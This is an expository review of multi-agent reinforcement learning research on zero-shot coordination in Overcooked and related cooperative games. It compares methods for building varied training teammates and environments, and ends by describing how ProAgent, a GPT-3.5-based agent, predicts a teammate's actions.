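In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods in a cooking game called Burrito-PO, in which each player sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. They used 12 held-out teammates with different preferences. In the open layout, fictitious co-play earned 141.6 points and maximum-entropy training earned 115.9. On the other three layouts, the two scored within a few points of each other. These results didn't reproduce the advantage that Zhao and colleagues found for the entropy bonus.

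Newer methods did better in the open layout. GAMMA, which learns a model of teammates' behaviour from recorded games and uses it to generate new teammates, scored 163.3. GOAT, which searches a similar model for challenging teammates, scored 165.5. PIP, the method Yang and colleagues proposed, scored 249.0. In a layout that forces the players to cooperate, all the methods did poorly, averaging between 17.6 and 25.4, and the differences were too small to rank them.

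Maximum-entropy training is still used, partly as a component of other systems. Generative methods such as GAMMA can learn from games played by a maximum-entropy population. In an October 2026 comparison by Teiletche and colleagues, CoMeDi was the strongest of the older methods in Overcooked. Neither that comparison nor the one by Yang and colleagues included COLE, so it is unclear how COLE ranks now.

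### Teammates that begin as descriptions

Teiletche and colleagues set out to vary what teammates do rather than how they move. Their system, PopGen, uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to invent the teammates. The model reads a description of the game and proposes ways of playing it, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It writes more proposals than needed and attaches a probability to each, a prompting technique that draws out less typical answers. In a second request, the model merges the proposals and keeps the best.

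To measure how varied the descriptions are, another model converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. With every embedding $e_k$ scaled to length 1, the diversity of the set is the average distance between pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2\,(1 - e_k^{\top}e_\ell)}$$

Identical descriptions get a diversity score of 0. Nonsense could score highly on diversity, so a language model also grades each description's quality out of 15, based on how realistic, specific and relevant to the game it is. When the model wrote each description without seeing the others, quality was 14.45 but diversity was only 0.446. PopGen's descriptions scored somewhat lower on quality (12.74) but much higher on diversity (0.728).

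PopGen then turns each description into a program:

1. The language model writes a Python function that chooses a move from what the player observes.
2. The system plays the function several times alongside a fixed scripted teammate.
3. A model that can read images looks at screenshots and game records, and decides for each episode whether the player behaved as described.
4. If too few episodes match, a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, diagnoses the fault and the first model rewrites the code. The system keeps the best of up to five attempts.

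In one foraging game, this advice led to a fix for code that had swapped north and south. Without the advisor, the revised code tried to pick up food without checking whether the teammate was close enough to help.

The finished programs matched their descriptions in 66% of episodes on average, and in 63% in Overcooked, when tested from starting positions that the system had not used for revisions. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the programs and judged whether they matched. The alternative was to have the language model write a reward function for each description and train a neural network on it. Those teammates matched their descriptions in 43% of episodes and took about 48 minutes each to produce, compared with 8 seconds for a program.

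Finally, Teiletche and colleagues froze four of these programs and trained an agent against them, favoring difficult teammates as Zhao and colleagues had.

### PopGen's results with scripted teammates

The researchers tested the agent in four games. In the rendezvous game, two players earn 2 points if they meet at one of four landmarks. In the foraging game, some food is too heavy for one player to collect. In the hunting game, a player can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points, or two can catch a stag together for 2. The last game was Overcooked in a large open kitchen, where a player has to start the pot. The team earns points for each subtask, so its scores can't be converted directly into a number of soups.

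Each game has four held-out teammates, written by hand and never shown to the language models. In Overcooked, each of the four does only part of the job. One loads onions, another loads onions and starts the pot, and the other two fetch dishes and serve, with one of them waiting at the pot until the soup is ready.

The table gives each method's score with whichever held-out teammate it did worst with, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation.

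| Training population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PopGen | 1.41 ± 0.89 | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 1.33 ± 0.13 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| Self-play agents | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 1.07 ± 0.14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.62 ± 0.57 | 0.68 ± 0.14 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 ± 0.52 | 0.49 ± 0.08 | 0.64 ± 0.21 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

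PopGen clearly leads in the hunting game. In the rendezvous game it is level with CoMeDi, and in the foraging game its margin over the self-play population is small compared with the variation between runs. In Overcooked, PopGen's deviation is larger than its average score, which suggests that one or two good runs account for most of that score. CoMeDi scores lower there, at 11.2, but varies much less between runs.

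The average scores in Overcooked also need careful reading, because one teammate accounts for PopGen's lead. PopGen averaged 121 over the four held-out teammates and CoMeDi 86, but with the teammate that loads onions and starts the pot, PopGen scored 341 and CoMeDi 81. With the two teammates that serve, CoMeDi scored 141 and 112, while PopGen scored 53 with each. If the teammate that loads onions and starts the pot is excluded, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47.

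### Gaps in what an agent learns to do

The table helps explain these scores. It shows how each agent's completed subtasks in Overcooked divide among four steps, averaged over the held-out teammates.

| Training population | Onion into pot | Start pot | Pick up soup | Serve soup |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PopGen | 26% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| Self-play agents | 0% | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Fictitious co-play | 0% | 0% | 62% | 38% |
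| Maximum entropy | 9% | 13% | 52% | 26% |
| CoMeDi | 68% | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Since the self-play teammates mostly loaded onions, an agent that trained with them could leave that job to its teammate and never learned to do it. When it was paired with a teammate that only fetched dishes and served, nobody loaded the pot and the team scored zero. With that same teammate, the PopGen agent put about five onions in the pot per episode, and CoMeDi's agent put in about 13.

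When paired with the teammate that loads onions but never starts the pot, the agent from the self-play population picked up a dish 22 times per episode and served nothing, because neither player started cooking. CoMeDi's agent, by contrast, loaded plenty of onions but served only about two soups when its teammate had already loaded and started the pot, while PopGen's agent served about eight.

Checkpoints did not help fictitious co-play here, since an early copy of an onion-loading agent does the same job less well. However, Teiletche and colleagues used only four self-play runs, compared with 32 in Strouse and colleagues' work. Their self-play policies also cooked poorly, with serving making up less than half a percent of the recorded steps in each of the 20 policies they examined. These populations contained teammates that had never properly learned the whole task, and a larger, better-trained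 population might not leave the same gap.

To see how many teammates are needed, the researchers trained Overcooked agents with between one and eight different PopGen programs. They always filled eight places, duplicating programs where needed, so the amount of training stayed the same. With one or two different programs, every agent failed completely with at least one held-out teammate. With three or more, the worst-case score rose, to at most 39. Adding the fourth program raised the average score by 34%, but beyond four both diversity and average score levelled off.

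Four may be enough because the kitchen has only a handful of separate jobs. The held-out teammates are also defined by those jobs, which suits a population built from role descriptions. Teiletche and colleagues did not test with people, who may be difficult to work with in ways that job descriptions don't capture. Other experiments cast doubt on whether measured diversity predicts cooperation at all. Jha and colleagues vary the kitchens instead of the teammates.

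### Trained agents that also predict their teammate

An agent can train with varied teammates and still respond to all of them in much the same way, so some methods give the trained agent a separate way to work out what its teammate is doing.

E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) varies the training teammate without first building a population. According to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), the teammate acts at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the agent's own current policy. A second network predicts the teammate's action, and the agent's policy receives the prediction as an extra input. The random moves lead the agent into situations that plain self-play would miss, but they do not expose it to a teammate with its own settled convention, so E3T relies on its predictions to cope with one.

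Tests of E3T have given mixed results. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) ranked it second, behind the paper's own method and ahead of GAMMA and a plain best response to a population. In the restricted-view game from Yang and colleagues, E3T scored below fictitious co-play on all four layouts. On the open layout, it scored 55.3 points and fictitious co-play scored 141.6. The restricted view may be part of the reason, because a teammate's next move is much harder to predict when the teammate is out of sight, but neither study tested this.

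PIP addresses that difficulty by adding a network that estimates where a hidden teammate is and what it is likely to do, both immediately and later on. Like GAMMA, it trains with generated teammates. In the open layout, these estimates raised the score from 181.6 to 249.0. When Yang and colleagues erased the estimates from a trained agent, its score fell most with the teammates that spent the most time out of view. The 66 participants in their human study earned more with PIP than with GAMMA or GOAT, and most often ranked it first.

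Ni and colleagues use predictions to choose among several specialist policies. They argue that a single best-response policy tends to become a fixed compromise, because adapting requires it to learn several strategies and remember enough to tell which one fits. In their signalling game, Bob has to work out which code Alice uses. The single policy did about as well as their method when the training population was small, but it did worse as the population grew because it struggled with the number of codes.

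For Overcooked, they trained a population of ten pairs and gave each agent its own random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate or delivering a soup. They then grouped the pairs by how well their members could be swapped. If $J_{AB}$ is the return when the first player comes from pair $A$ and the second from pair $B$, the similarity of the two pairs is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{J_{AB} + J_{BA}}{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}$$

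If two pairs each earn 200 points, but only 50 after swapping partners, their similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. A clustering method groups similar pairs and determines the number of groups, which was three in a large open kitchen. The researchers then trained one specialist agent for each group.

To choose a suitable specialist, the agent must tell which group a new teammate resembles. Ni and colleagues trained prediction networks, which they describe as theory-of-mind models, to estimate the teammate's next purposeful action, such as dropping an onion in a particular pot. One network learned from all the groups, and each of the others learned from a single group. During a game, the agent adds up how far each group's predictions have differed from the general network's, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total. It starts with a random specialist because it has not yet seen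 the teammate act, and it can switch at every step.

This method matched or beat a single best response on six of seven layouts when players could see the whole kitchen, and on all seven when they could not. When the researchers increased the population from 5 to 75 teammates in Counter Circuit, both approaches improved, but the specialists gained more. Removing either the grouping or the prediction-based choice lowered the scores. Networks that predicted single moves, such as a step to the left, guided the choice of specialist nearly as well as networks that predicted whole tasks.

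The held-out teammates came from the same training method as the population, with different random bonuses, so they were new to the agent but similar in kind to the teammates it had trained with. The agent cannot develop a new response during the game, so it would still use one of its existing specialists with a person whose habits match none of the groups.

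## Whether more varied teammates or more varied tasks help

Population methods assume that an agent copes better with new teammates when its training teammates differ more. Strouse and colleagues drew this idea from earlier work in which varying either the task or the other players during training made agents more robust. More recent experiments have tested which kind of variety matters and how much an agent needs. In one, the most varied population produced the worst agent. In another, an agent learned to work with new teammates by training only with copies of itself in a kitchen that kept changing.

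### A more varied population with worse results

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to build the most varied training population they could. Their paper, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, appeared in *ToM4AI 2026*, workshop proceedings that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) edited. The paper uses a quality-diversity search, which looks for solutions that are both good and different from each other. The search sorts two-cook teams into a grid by how many onions they pick up, how many dishes they pick up and how many ingredients they put in the pot. Each count has ten divisions, which makes 1,000 cells, and each cell keeps the highest-scoring team found for that combination.

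The researchers trained one agent with this population and others with populations from four earlier methods: fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, TrajeDi and HSP. TrajeDi rewards teammates for producing different trajectories. HSP gives each teammate its own random reward weights for subtasks, so one might be rewarded mostly for handling onions and another for handling dishes.

They measured variety in three ways. Spread in skill is the variance of the teams' average returns. Spread in subtasks compares how often each team completes each subtask:

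$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \log(\lambda_i + 10^{-6})$$

Here $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_5$ are the variances along the five directions in which the counts vary most, so $V$ is large only if the teams differ in several independent ways. The third measure applies the same formula to the teams' subtask counts and returns together.

They also tested whether each agent had learned to respond to its teammate in particular. The agent plays the first half of an episode with training teammate $i$ and the second half with training teammate $j$, for a return of $J_{ij}$. The loss from the swap is

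$$\Delta_{ij} = J_{ii} - J_{ij}$$

When teammate $j$ replaces teammate $i$ without warning, an agent that has worked out how $i$ behaves should lose points, while one that plays the same way with everyone should lose little. The table gives averages over six Overcooked layouts, with the score for new teammates normalized.

| Training population | Score with new teammates | Loss from swap | Spread in subtasks | Subtasks and skill | Spread in skill |
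|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 8.61 | 9.22 | 14.32 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.47 | 9.82 | 6.65 | 7.50 | 16.97 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 16.24 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.38 | 11.84 | 7.46 | 8.20 | 16.36 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.24 | −8.55 | 10.34 | 10.72 | 4.77 |

The quality-diversity population had by far the widest spread in subtasks, and its agent did worst with new teammates. Rank correlation runs from −1 when two orderings are opposite to 1 when they are identical. The correlation with the final score was 0.3 for spread in skill, −0.4 for each of the other two measures of variety, and 0.7 for the loss from the swap. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population helps if it teaches the agent to model its teammates, and that variety alone does not do this.

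The first half of that conclusion is much less secure than the second. A correlation of 0.7 over five populations is weak evidence, because 14 of the 120 possible orderings would agree at least that well. Fictitious co-play had the second-largest loss from the swap but the second-lowest score. A swap can also lower the score for a reason unrelated to modelling, since the replacement takes over a half-finished kitchen that it might never have produced itself.

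The populations also differed in ways other than variety. The quality-diversity search started from one pretrained agent, adjusted only the last layer of its network, and kept the best team in each cell. The resulting teammates were all of similar skill, so the agent had little practice with weak ones. Strouse and colleagues' agents had scored less than half as much with a human proxy when their population lacked early checkpoints, and something similar may have happened here. HSP may have come first partly because the benchmark that supplied the new teammates builds them much as HSP builds its population, with random weights on subtasks.

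The negative swap result is still puzzling because the agent had met teammates with very different habits and apparently learned to ignore the differences. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) offers a possible explanation: agents with a memory learn to model a teammate only if their own best policy depends on what that teammate is like. If two cooks pick up very different numbers of dishes but the agent's best routine is the same with both, the extra variety gives it no reason to watch them.

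### Changing the kitchen instead of the teammate

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the tasks and the other players separately. They used four games, including a version of Overcooked, and trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels. Agents needed about 1,000 training levels to score almost as well on 100 new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, they trained groups of one to eight agents, or up to 16 in a capture-the-flag game. Larger groups produced better agents in that game and in Overcooked. Going from one agent to two helped substantially, and adding more helped less. In the other two games, group size made no difference.

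These agents met members of other training groups but no people. Jha and colleagues went further and asked whether varied tasks could replace varied teammates altogether. In their method, cross-environment cooperation, one agent trains in self-play on a stream of generated layouts. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the range of layouts and $J(\pi, \pi; m)$ is the agent's return with its own copy in layout $m$, training looks for

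$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\left[J(\pi, \pi; m)\right]$$

Instead of training an agent with many teammates in one kitchen, as a population method does, this method trains it with a copy of itself in many kitchens. An agent that always trains in the same kitchen can learn a fixed sequence, such as walking to the third square from the left and interacting. That sequence soon fails when the kitchen changes, so the agent has to learn to find an onion and carry it to a pot wherever they are. It also has to deal with its copy in many different positions, and a new teammate may be no more unfamiliar than the copy was.

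The first test of varied tasks used a small grid game in which two players lose one point per step and earn three for each step they are on different green squares. In the varied version, the players and green squares started each episode in new positions, and training never included the original arrangement. With separately trained teammates, an agent trained this way scored 0.931 on the original arrangement, close to the 0.955 of an ideal player, which also needs three steps to reach its square. It scored 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. Agents trained with fictitious co-play on the original arrangement did better there than self-play agents, but they failed when the squares moved.

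In a harder version of the game, players could earn the reward on either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones, so they also had to settle on a colour. The cross-environment agent's score with new teammates fell to 0.404, still above the 0.251 for fictitious co-play and 0.083 for self-play. The method may have helped less here because moving the squares gives an agent no reason to prefer green to pink.

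### Cross-environment cooperation in Overcooked

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard layouts and places the dispensers, pots and serving areas at random, ensuring that the players can still make soup. It sometimes also rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. The program can generate up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ kitchens. It rejects any kitchen whose items match a standard arrangement, so the agent trained with the standard walls but never with the standard arrangements of items. Every method trained for three billion steps.

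In 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T, the method that mixes random moves into a copy's play, scored zero with separately trained teammates. Both had trained in a single layout, so this result is mainly about new kitchens and is little evidence about new teammates. The five standard layouts are a better test of cooperation with new teammates. The cross-environment agent averaged 130.51 points in cross-play there, more than either of the other methods, even though they had trained in those layouts and it had not. Training it for another 100 million steps in one standard layout raised its score there but lowered its score in the 100 new kitchens.

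Kang, Lee and colleagues later reran both methods in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Contrary to the earlier result, fictitious co-play scored higher than training on varied kitchens in four of the five standard layouts. The gap was wide in Counter Circuit (107 to 52) and Forced Coordination (140 to 81). Whether training on varied kitchens does better in a familiar layout therefore seems to depend on the implementation and on how well the fictitious co-play population was trained.

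Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 each for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each person played short games with the different agents and answered seven questions after each one. E3T scored highest. The cross-environment agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play (p < .001), and people rated it a better teammate than E3T. They found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. People also rated the version with extra practice in the layout significantly higher than E3T (p < .01).

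The researchers suggest that the cross-environment agent loses points because it adapts to people even when they play badly, and gets out of their way when it could be cooking. E3T had trained in these two layouts and may have been better at delivering soup steadily regardless of how the person played. An agent that earns a high return is therefore not necessarily a good teammate, even though the game's only stated goal is to deliver soup. Agents that had trained in a different single layout also failed with people, and received the worst ratings for frustration.

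The agents' paths in Counter Circuit help explain the collisions. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they struggled together. The cross-environment agent could play with either of them. It moved around more of the kitchen and spent most time near the dispensers, both pots and the serving area.

### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues tried varying the teammates as well as the kitchens by adding E3T's partly random teammates to cross-environment training. The average score on the five standard layouts fell from 130.51 to 28.21, and the agent's reward during training was only about half as high after the same number of steps. They thought the combination might need a larger network and longer training.

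CECP, the system in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, takes a more gradual approach. Patrick Zhang, Liang and colleagues first train several agents separately with cross-environment cooperation. They freeze six of these and keep early, middle and late checkpoints of each, as fictitious co-play does. A new agent then trains with teammates $\pi_p$ from this population $\mathcal{P}$ in generated kitchens:

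$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; \pi_p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_p; m)\right]$$

The agent also learns to predict the next state of the kitchen. A network with a memory condenses what the agent has observed so far into a list of numbers, $z$. One part of the network uses $z$ to choose an action, and another uses $z$ and that action to predict the next state. Training penalizes bad predictions:

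$$J_{\text{CECP}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. The next state depends on both the agent's move and the teammate's, so $z$ has to contain some information about what the teammate is likely to do. For example, to predict that a pot will gain an onion, the network has to anticipate that the teammate will drop one in.

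The researchers tested CECP in a foraging game where two players earn a reward only if they both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar teammates and goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. The cross-environment agent coped with new positions but did worse with new teammates. When both were new, it earned about half as much as CECP.

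This seems to conflict with the result from Jha and colleagues' original grid game, where varied tasks alone were nearly enough. A likely reason is that the players in that game need different squares, and in most random arrangements each can reach one of them sooner than the other player can. In the foraging game, the players need the same goal, but each will often be closer to a different one. Separate training runs can therefore settle on different rules for choosing a goal, even when the goals are moved around during training.

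In Overcooked, CECP scored higher than the cross-environment agent and the population methods, both in cross-play and with human proxies. Unlike the population methods, it had not trained on the five standard arrangements. The researchers also paired 73 people with six agents, for 200 steps each, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP earned the highest average return, and people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. The study did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' study, so CECP's lead over older methods is not fully established. CECP also took more training, with three billion steps for each teammate and another three billion for the agent.

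Without the next-state prediction, CECP's cross-play score was clearly lower throughout training. So some of CECP's lead over the cross-environment agent must come from the prediction rather than from its varied teammates.

A simple classifier could tell from the numbers in CECP's $z$ whether the current teammate came from an early, middle or late checkpoint, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. The classifier could not do this with the cross-environment agent. CECP also used the information. In one Coordination Ring position, it held an onion when the top pot had two onions and the right-hand pot had one. With a skilled teammate, it put the onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, which the teammate could be expected to fill, but with a weak teammate it went to the top pot and completed a soup itself.

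The agent's estimate of a human teammate's skill loosely followed how much experience that person reported having with the game. The researchers note that $z$ captures a teammate's general skill level better than its specific intentions.

### Measured diversity does not predict the best method

Patrick Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the training teammates differed, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probabilities with which teammate $j$ chooses each action in state $s$, and $\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the average over $N$ teammates, then

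$$\text{JSD} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[H(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy, as in maximum-entropy training. The first term is high when the population as a whole is unpredictable. The second term subtracts the unpredictability of the individual teammates, which corrects the weakness of the plain entropy bonus. Two teammates who always go opposite ways still get $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but two who both choose by coin toss now get $\log 2 - \log 2 = 0$, because they behave alike.

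The table gives the divergence for populations of eight in each standard layout. The figure in brackets is the divergence between the two most similar teammates, so a low figure indicates near-duplicates.

| Layout | CoMeDi | Maximum entropy | Fictitious co-play | CECP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All layouts | 0.429 (0.079) | 0.336 (0.005) | 0.309 (0.067) | 0.299 (0.089) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 0.389 (0.079) | 0.370 (0.069) | 0.242 (0.067) | 0.387 (0.151) |
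| Coordination Ring | 0.456 (0.169) | 0.409 (0.124) | 0.384 (0.152) | 0.245 (0.089) |
| Counter Circuit | 0.493 (0.179) | 0.366 (0.136) | 0.377 (0.137) | 0.334 (0.131) |
| Cramped Room | 0.467 (0.155) | 0.336 (0.120) | 0.261 (0.104) | 0.222 (0.093) |
| Forced Coordination | 0.342 (0.088) | 0.200 (0.005) | 0.281 (0.112) | 0.308 (0.127) |

CECP had the highest return in cross-play and with people. If the amount of diversity decided the outcome, CoMeDi, which chooses teammates that are incompatible with each other, should have come first and CECP last. The researchers point out that CECP's population avoids near-duplicates, such as the pair that gave maximum entropy its score of 0.005 in Forced Coordination. But people played in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where CECP's population was the least diverse of the four by both measures.

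CECP also had varied kitchens and next-state prediction, so the table does not show that diversity is useless. The measure also has the same flaw as the entropy bonus. It compares single moves, so it counts different routes to the same pot as diversity. McKee and colleagues noticed the same problem with their own measure, the chance that two agents choose different actions in the same state.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul argue in *Diversity Is Not All You Need* that teammates should be specialized as well as diverse, each with consistent habits of its own. They found that training teammates to score badly with each other, as CoMeDi does in part, produces populations with both qualities. But these teammates were overfit, which made them less useful to train with, so they added further training to reduce the overfitting. Such overfitting may help explain how CoMeDi can have the most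 diverse population and still produce a weaker agent than CECP.

### Teammates that avoid part of the kitchen

State blocking, which Kang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces varied teammates in a single kitchen by discouraging them from entering certain states. For example, a cook that avoids the shortest route to the pot has to take a longer one, so it plays competently but not at its best. The researchers think such a cook resembles a weak human player more than a teammate that makes random moves does.

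The teammate trains in self-play with a modified reward. If $\tilde{S}$ is the set of blocked states, it receives

$$\tilde{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \alpha \sum_{\tilde{s} \in \tilde{S}} \frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1} - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

The penalty grows as the teammate approaches a blocked state, but the teammate can still enter it. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The program keeps sampling new blocked states and gives them to the teammate as an input, so one network can learn many ways of working around them.

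The main agent trains alongside the blocked teammate with the ordinary reward. It plays with a copy of itself about half the time and with the blocked teammate the rest of the time, without knowing which states that teammate is avoiding. As in E3T, the main agent also predicts its teammate's next action, and its teammates occasionally make random moves.

Some states are essential, such as the one in which a cook picks up a dish, and a teammate that avoids them is no use to anybody. The program therefore estimates the cost of blocking each state, $\Delta V(\tilde{s})$, as the drop in the return it expects from the start of an episode. It then draws states with probability

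$$P(\tilde{s}) \propto \exp(-\beta\, \Delta V(\tilde{s}))$$

Training starts with $\beta = 0$, which makes all states equally likely, and raises it to 1, which makes costly blocks rare.

Kang and colleagues first tested this in a game where four agents have to cover four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, all equally good. With teammates from other training runs, the state-blocking agent scored 957, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play, 131 for E3T and 77 for self-play. All four scored at least 980 with their own copies. Separate runs of each method also met in Overcooked:

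| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | E3T | Cross-environment | State blocking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 38 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 98 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 165 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 105 | 81 | 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 226 | 251 | 493 |

State blocking led on four layouts and came within a few points of self-play on the fifth. In Counter Circuit, removing the blocked teammates lowered the score from 168 to 38, about the same as that of E3T, which uses most of the remaining parts. Removing only the copies lowered it to 69, and choosing the blocked states evenly throughout training gave 119. An agent evidently needs practice with a capable teammate as well as with blocked ones, and the blocked ones must still be able to cook.

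These comparisons somewhat favour state blocking, because the researchers tuned the penalty strength and the number of blocked states separately for each layout, while the cross-environment agent was a single policy for every layout.

Forty people then played 60-second games with seven kinds of agent on all five layouts, without knowing which was which. State blocking scored highest on every layout, had the fewest collisions per delivery and received the best ratings for how well the pair worked together. It averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, and E3T, the next best, averaged 2.6. E3T again did better with people than expected from its cross-play scores. CECP was not in the study.

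### What the training has to cover

Training teammates can vary in ways that do not matter for cooperation. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) gives an example from a game in which players score by reaching certain squares. One method produced teammates that differed only superficially, and an agent trained with them was not robust. The paper's own method, BRDiv, produced teammates that between them headed for every square with a reward, and agents trained with them did better with new teammates.

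*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) states the underlying aim more exactly, which is for the agent to learn a best response to every teammate it could meet. If two teammates call for the same response, the agent learns the same thing from both, however different they look. This fits PopGen's results in the open kitchen, where gains tailed off after the fourth program. Teiletche and colleagues suggest that by then the population represented most aspects of the game.

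How much this coverage helps depends on which teammates the agent later meets. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* acknowledges that its agent can adapt to new teammates only if they behave much like those in its training data. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that, in a game where each player controls part of the task, agents trained by fictitious co-play did worse when the test teammates were generated by a different procedure. Agents trained with teammates modelled on the limits of human perception and movement did not do worse, but they have not yet been tested with people.

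Even a large population can cover little variety. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that ten self-play runs in a simple version of Overcooked, with three checkpoints each, produced similar policies. The agent trained with these 30 teammates learned to leave the work to them and did badly when paired with another agent like itself.

Training in a wide range of situations explains why an agent that has only ever trained with its own copy should work well with people. Gessler and colleagues closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked by varying the starting states, and varying the kitchens does the same on a larger scale. An agent that can cook from any position has less need to know its teammate's routine, because it can carry on sensibly when the teammate does something unexpected. Such an agent would be expected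 to have few collisions, as Jha and colleagues found.

But practice in varied situations does not teach an agent which of several equally good solutions a new teammate will choose. The cross-environment agent lost more than half its score in the grid game when the players had to agree on a colour, and did poorly with new teammates in the foraging game. In those cases an agent needs practice with teammates that choose differently, and a memory that lets it follow their choices. State blocking is consistent with either explanation, since a cook who takes a detour is a different teammate and also creates new positions.

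Of the three explanations, the amount of diversity fits the evidence worst. Whether training covers the situations an agent will face explains most of the results in Overcooked, where a competent cook who stays out of the way can work with almost anyone. Covering the teammates an agent will meet matters more when more of the task depends on convention, and a few well-chosen teammates can then be enough. The agent needs both kinds of coverage before it meets its teammate, which is difficult if nobody knows who that will be.

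## How ProAgent predicts a teammate and plans around it

An agent built on a language model needs no training teammates, because it does not practise the task. ProAgent set the pattern for this approach in Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues first described it in 2023 and published the final version at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in March 2024. In the full system, the language model writes a prediction of its teammate's next action and chooses its own skill accordingly. If the teammate does something else, the scaffold corrects the prediction. However, the researchers left the prediction step out of their main experiments, so the system's best-known scores do not measure how well prediction works.

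ProAgent used the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, without further training. According to code notes from Zhang and colleagues, the main experiments took place between June and August 2023. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero and limited each reply to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *DuoCook* (October 2026), a cooking benchmark, tests GPT-6 Astra.

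ProAgent controls one player. The teammate follows its own policy and the two cannot exchange messages, so ProAgent has to work out the teammate's intentions from what happens in the kitchen.

### What the model reads

The fixed part of the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call the knowledge library, contains a task description, rules and demonstrations. The task description explains that the model controls one player and should cooperate with the other to get a high score. The rules list the skills and the conditions for using each one.

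| Skill | Conditions in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Pick up an onion | Empty hands |
| Put an onion in the pot | An onion in hand and fewer than three in the pot |
| Pick up a dish | Empty hands and a soup cooking or ready |
| Fill the dish with soup | A dish in hand and a soup cooking or ready |
| Deliver the soup | A dish of soup in hand |
| Put the item on the counter | Something in hand other than soup |
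| Wait | Between 1 and 20 time steps |

The condition for picking up a dish limits how far ahead ProAgent can act, because it should not fetch one while its teammate is still bringing the third onion. Waiting usually causes little delay, since fetching a dish often takes less time than cooking, and it lowers the risk of holding a dish when the pot still needs an onion.

Each demonstration gives a scene, an analysis of it, a prediction of the teammate's next skill and a plan for the agent. In one, the agent holds an onion, the teammate's hands are empty, and neither of the two pots is full. The analysis is that the agent should put its onion in a pot and the teammate should get another. The prediction for the teammate is therefore "pick up an onion", and the agent's plan is "put an onion in the pot". Demonstrations are optional, but the researchers strongly recommend them.

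The scaffold then adds its description of the current state. This includes the coordinates of the equipment, but Zhang and colleagues told the model not to use locations. When they had given GPT-3.5 the kitchen as a grid of symbols, it could not work out the distances. MiniGPT-4, an early model that accepts images, planned poorly from a picture of the kitchen.

As a result, the model cannot see which way a teammate is walking, the most obvious clue to what the teammate intends. It has to infer what a sensible cook would do next from what each player holds and what is in the pots. This works well with a sensible teammate, but to anticipate one with odd habits, the model also needs a record of what that teammate has done before.

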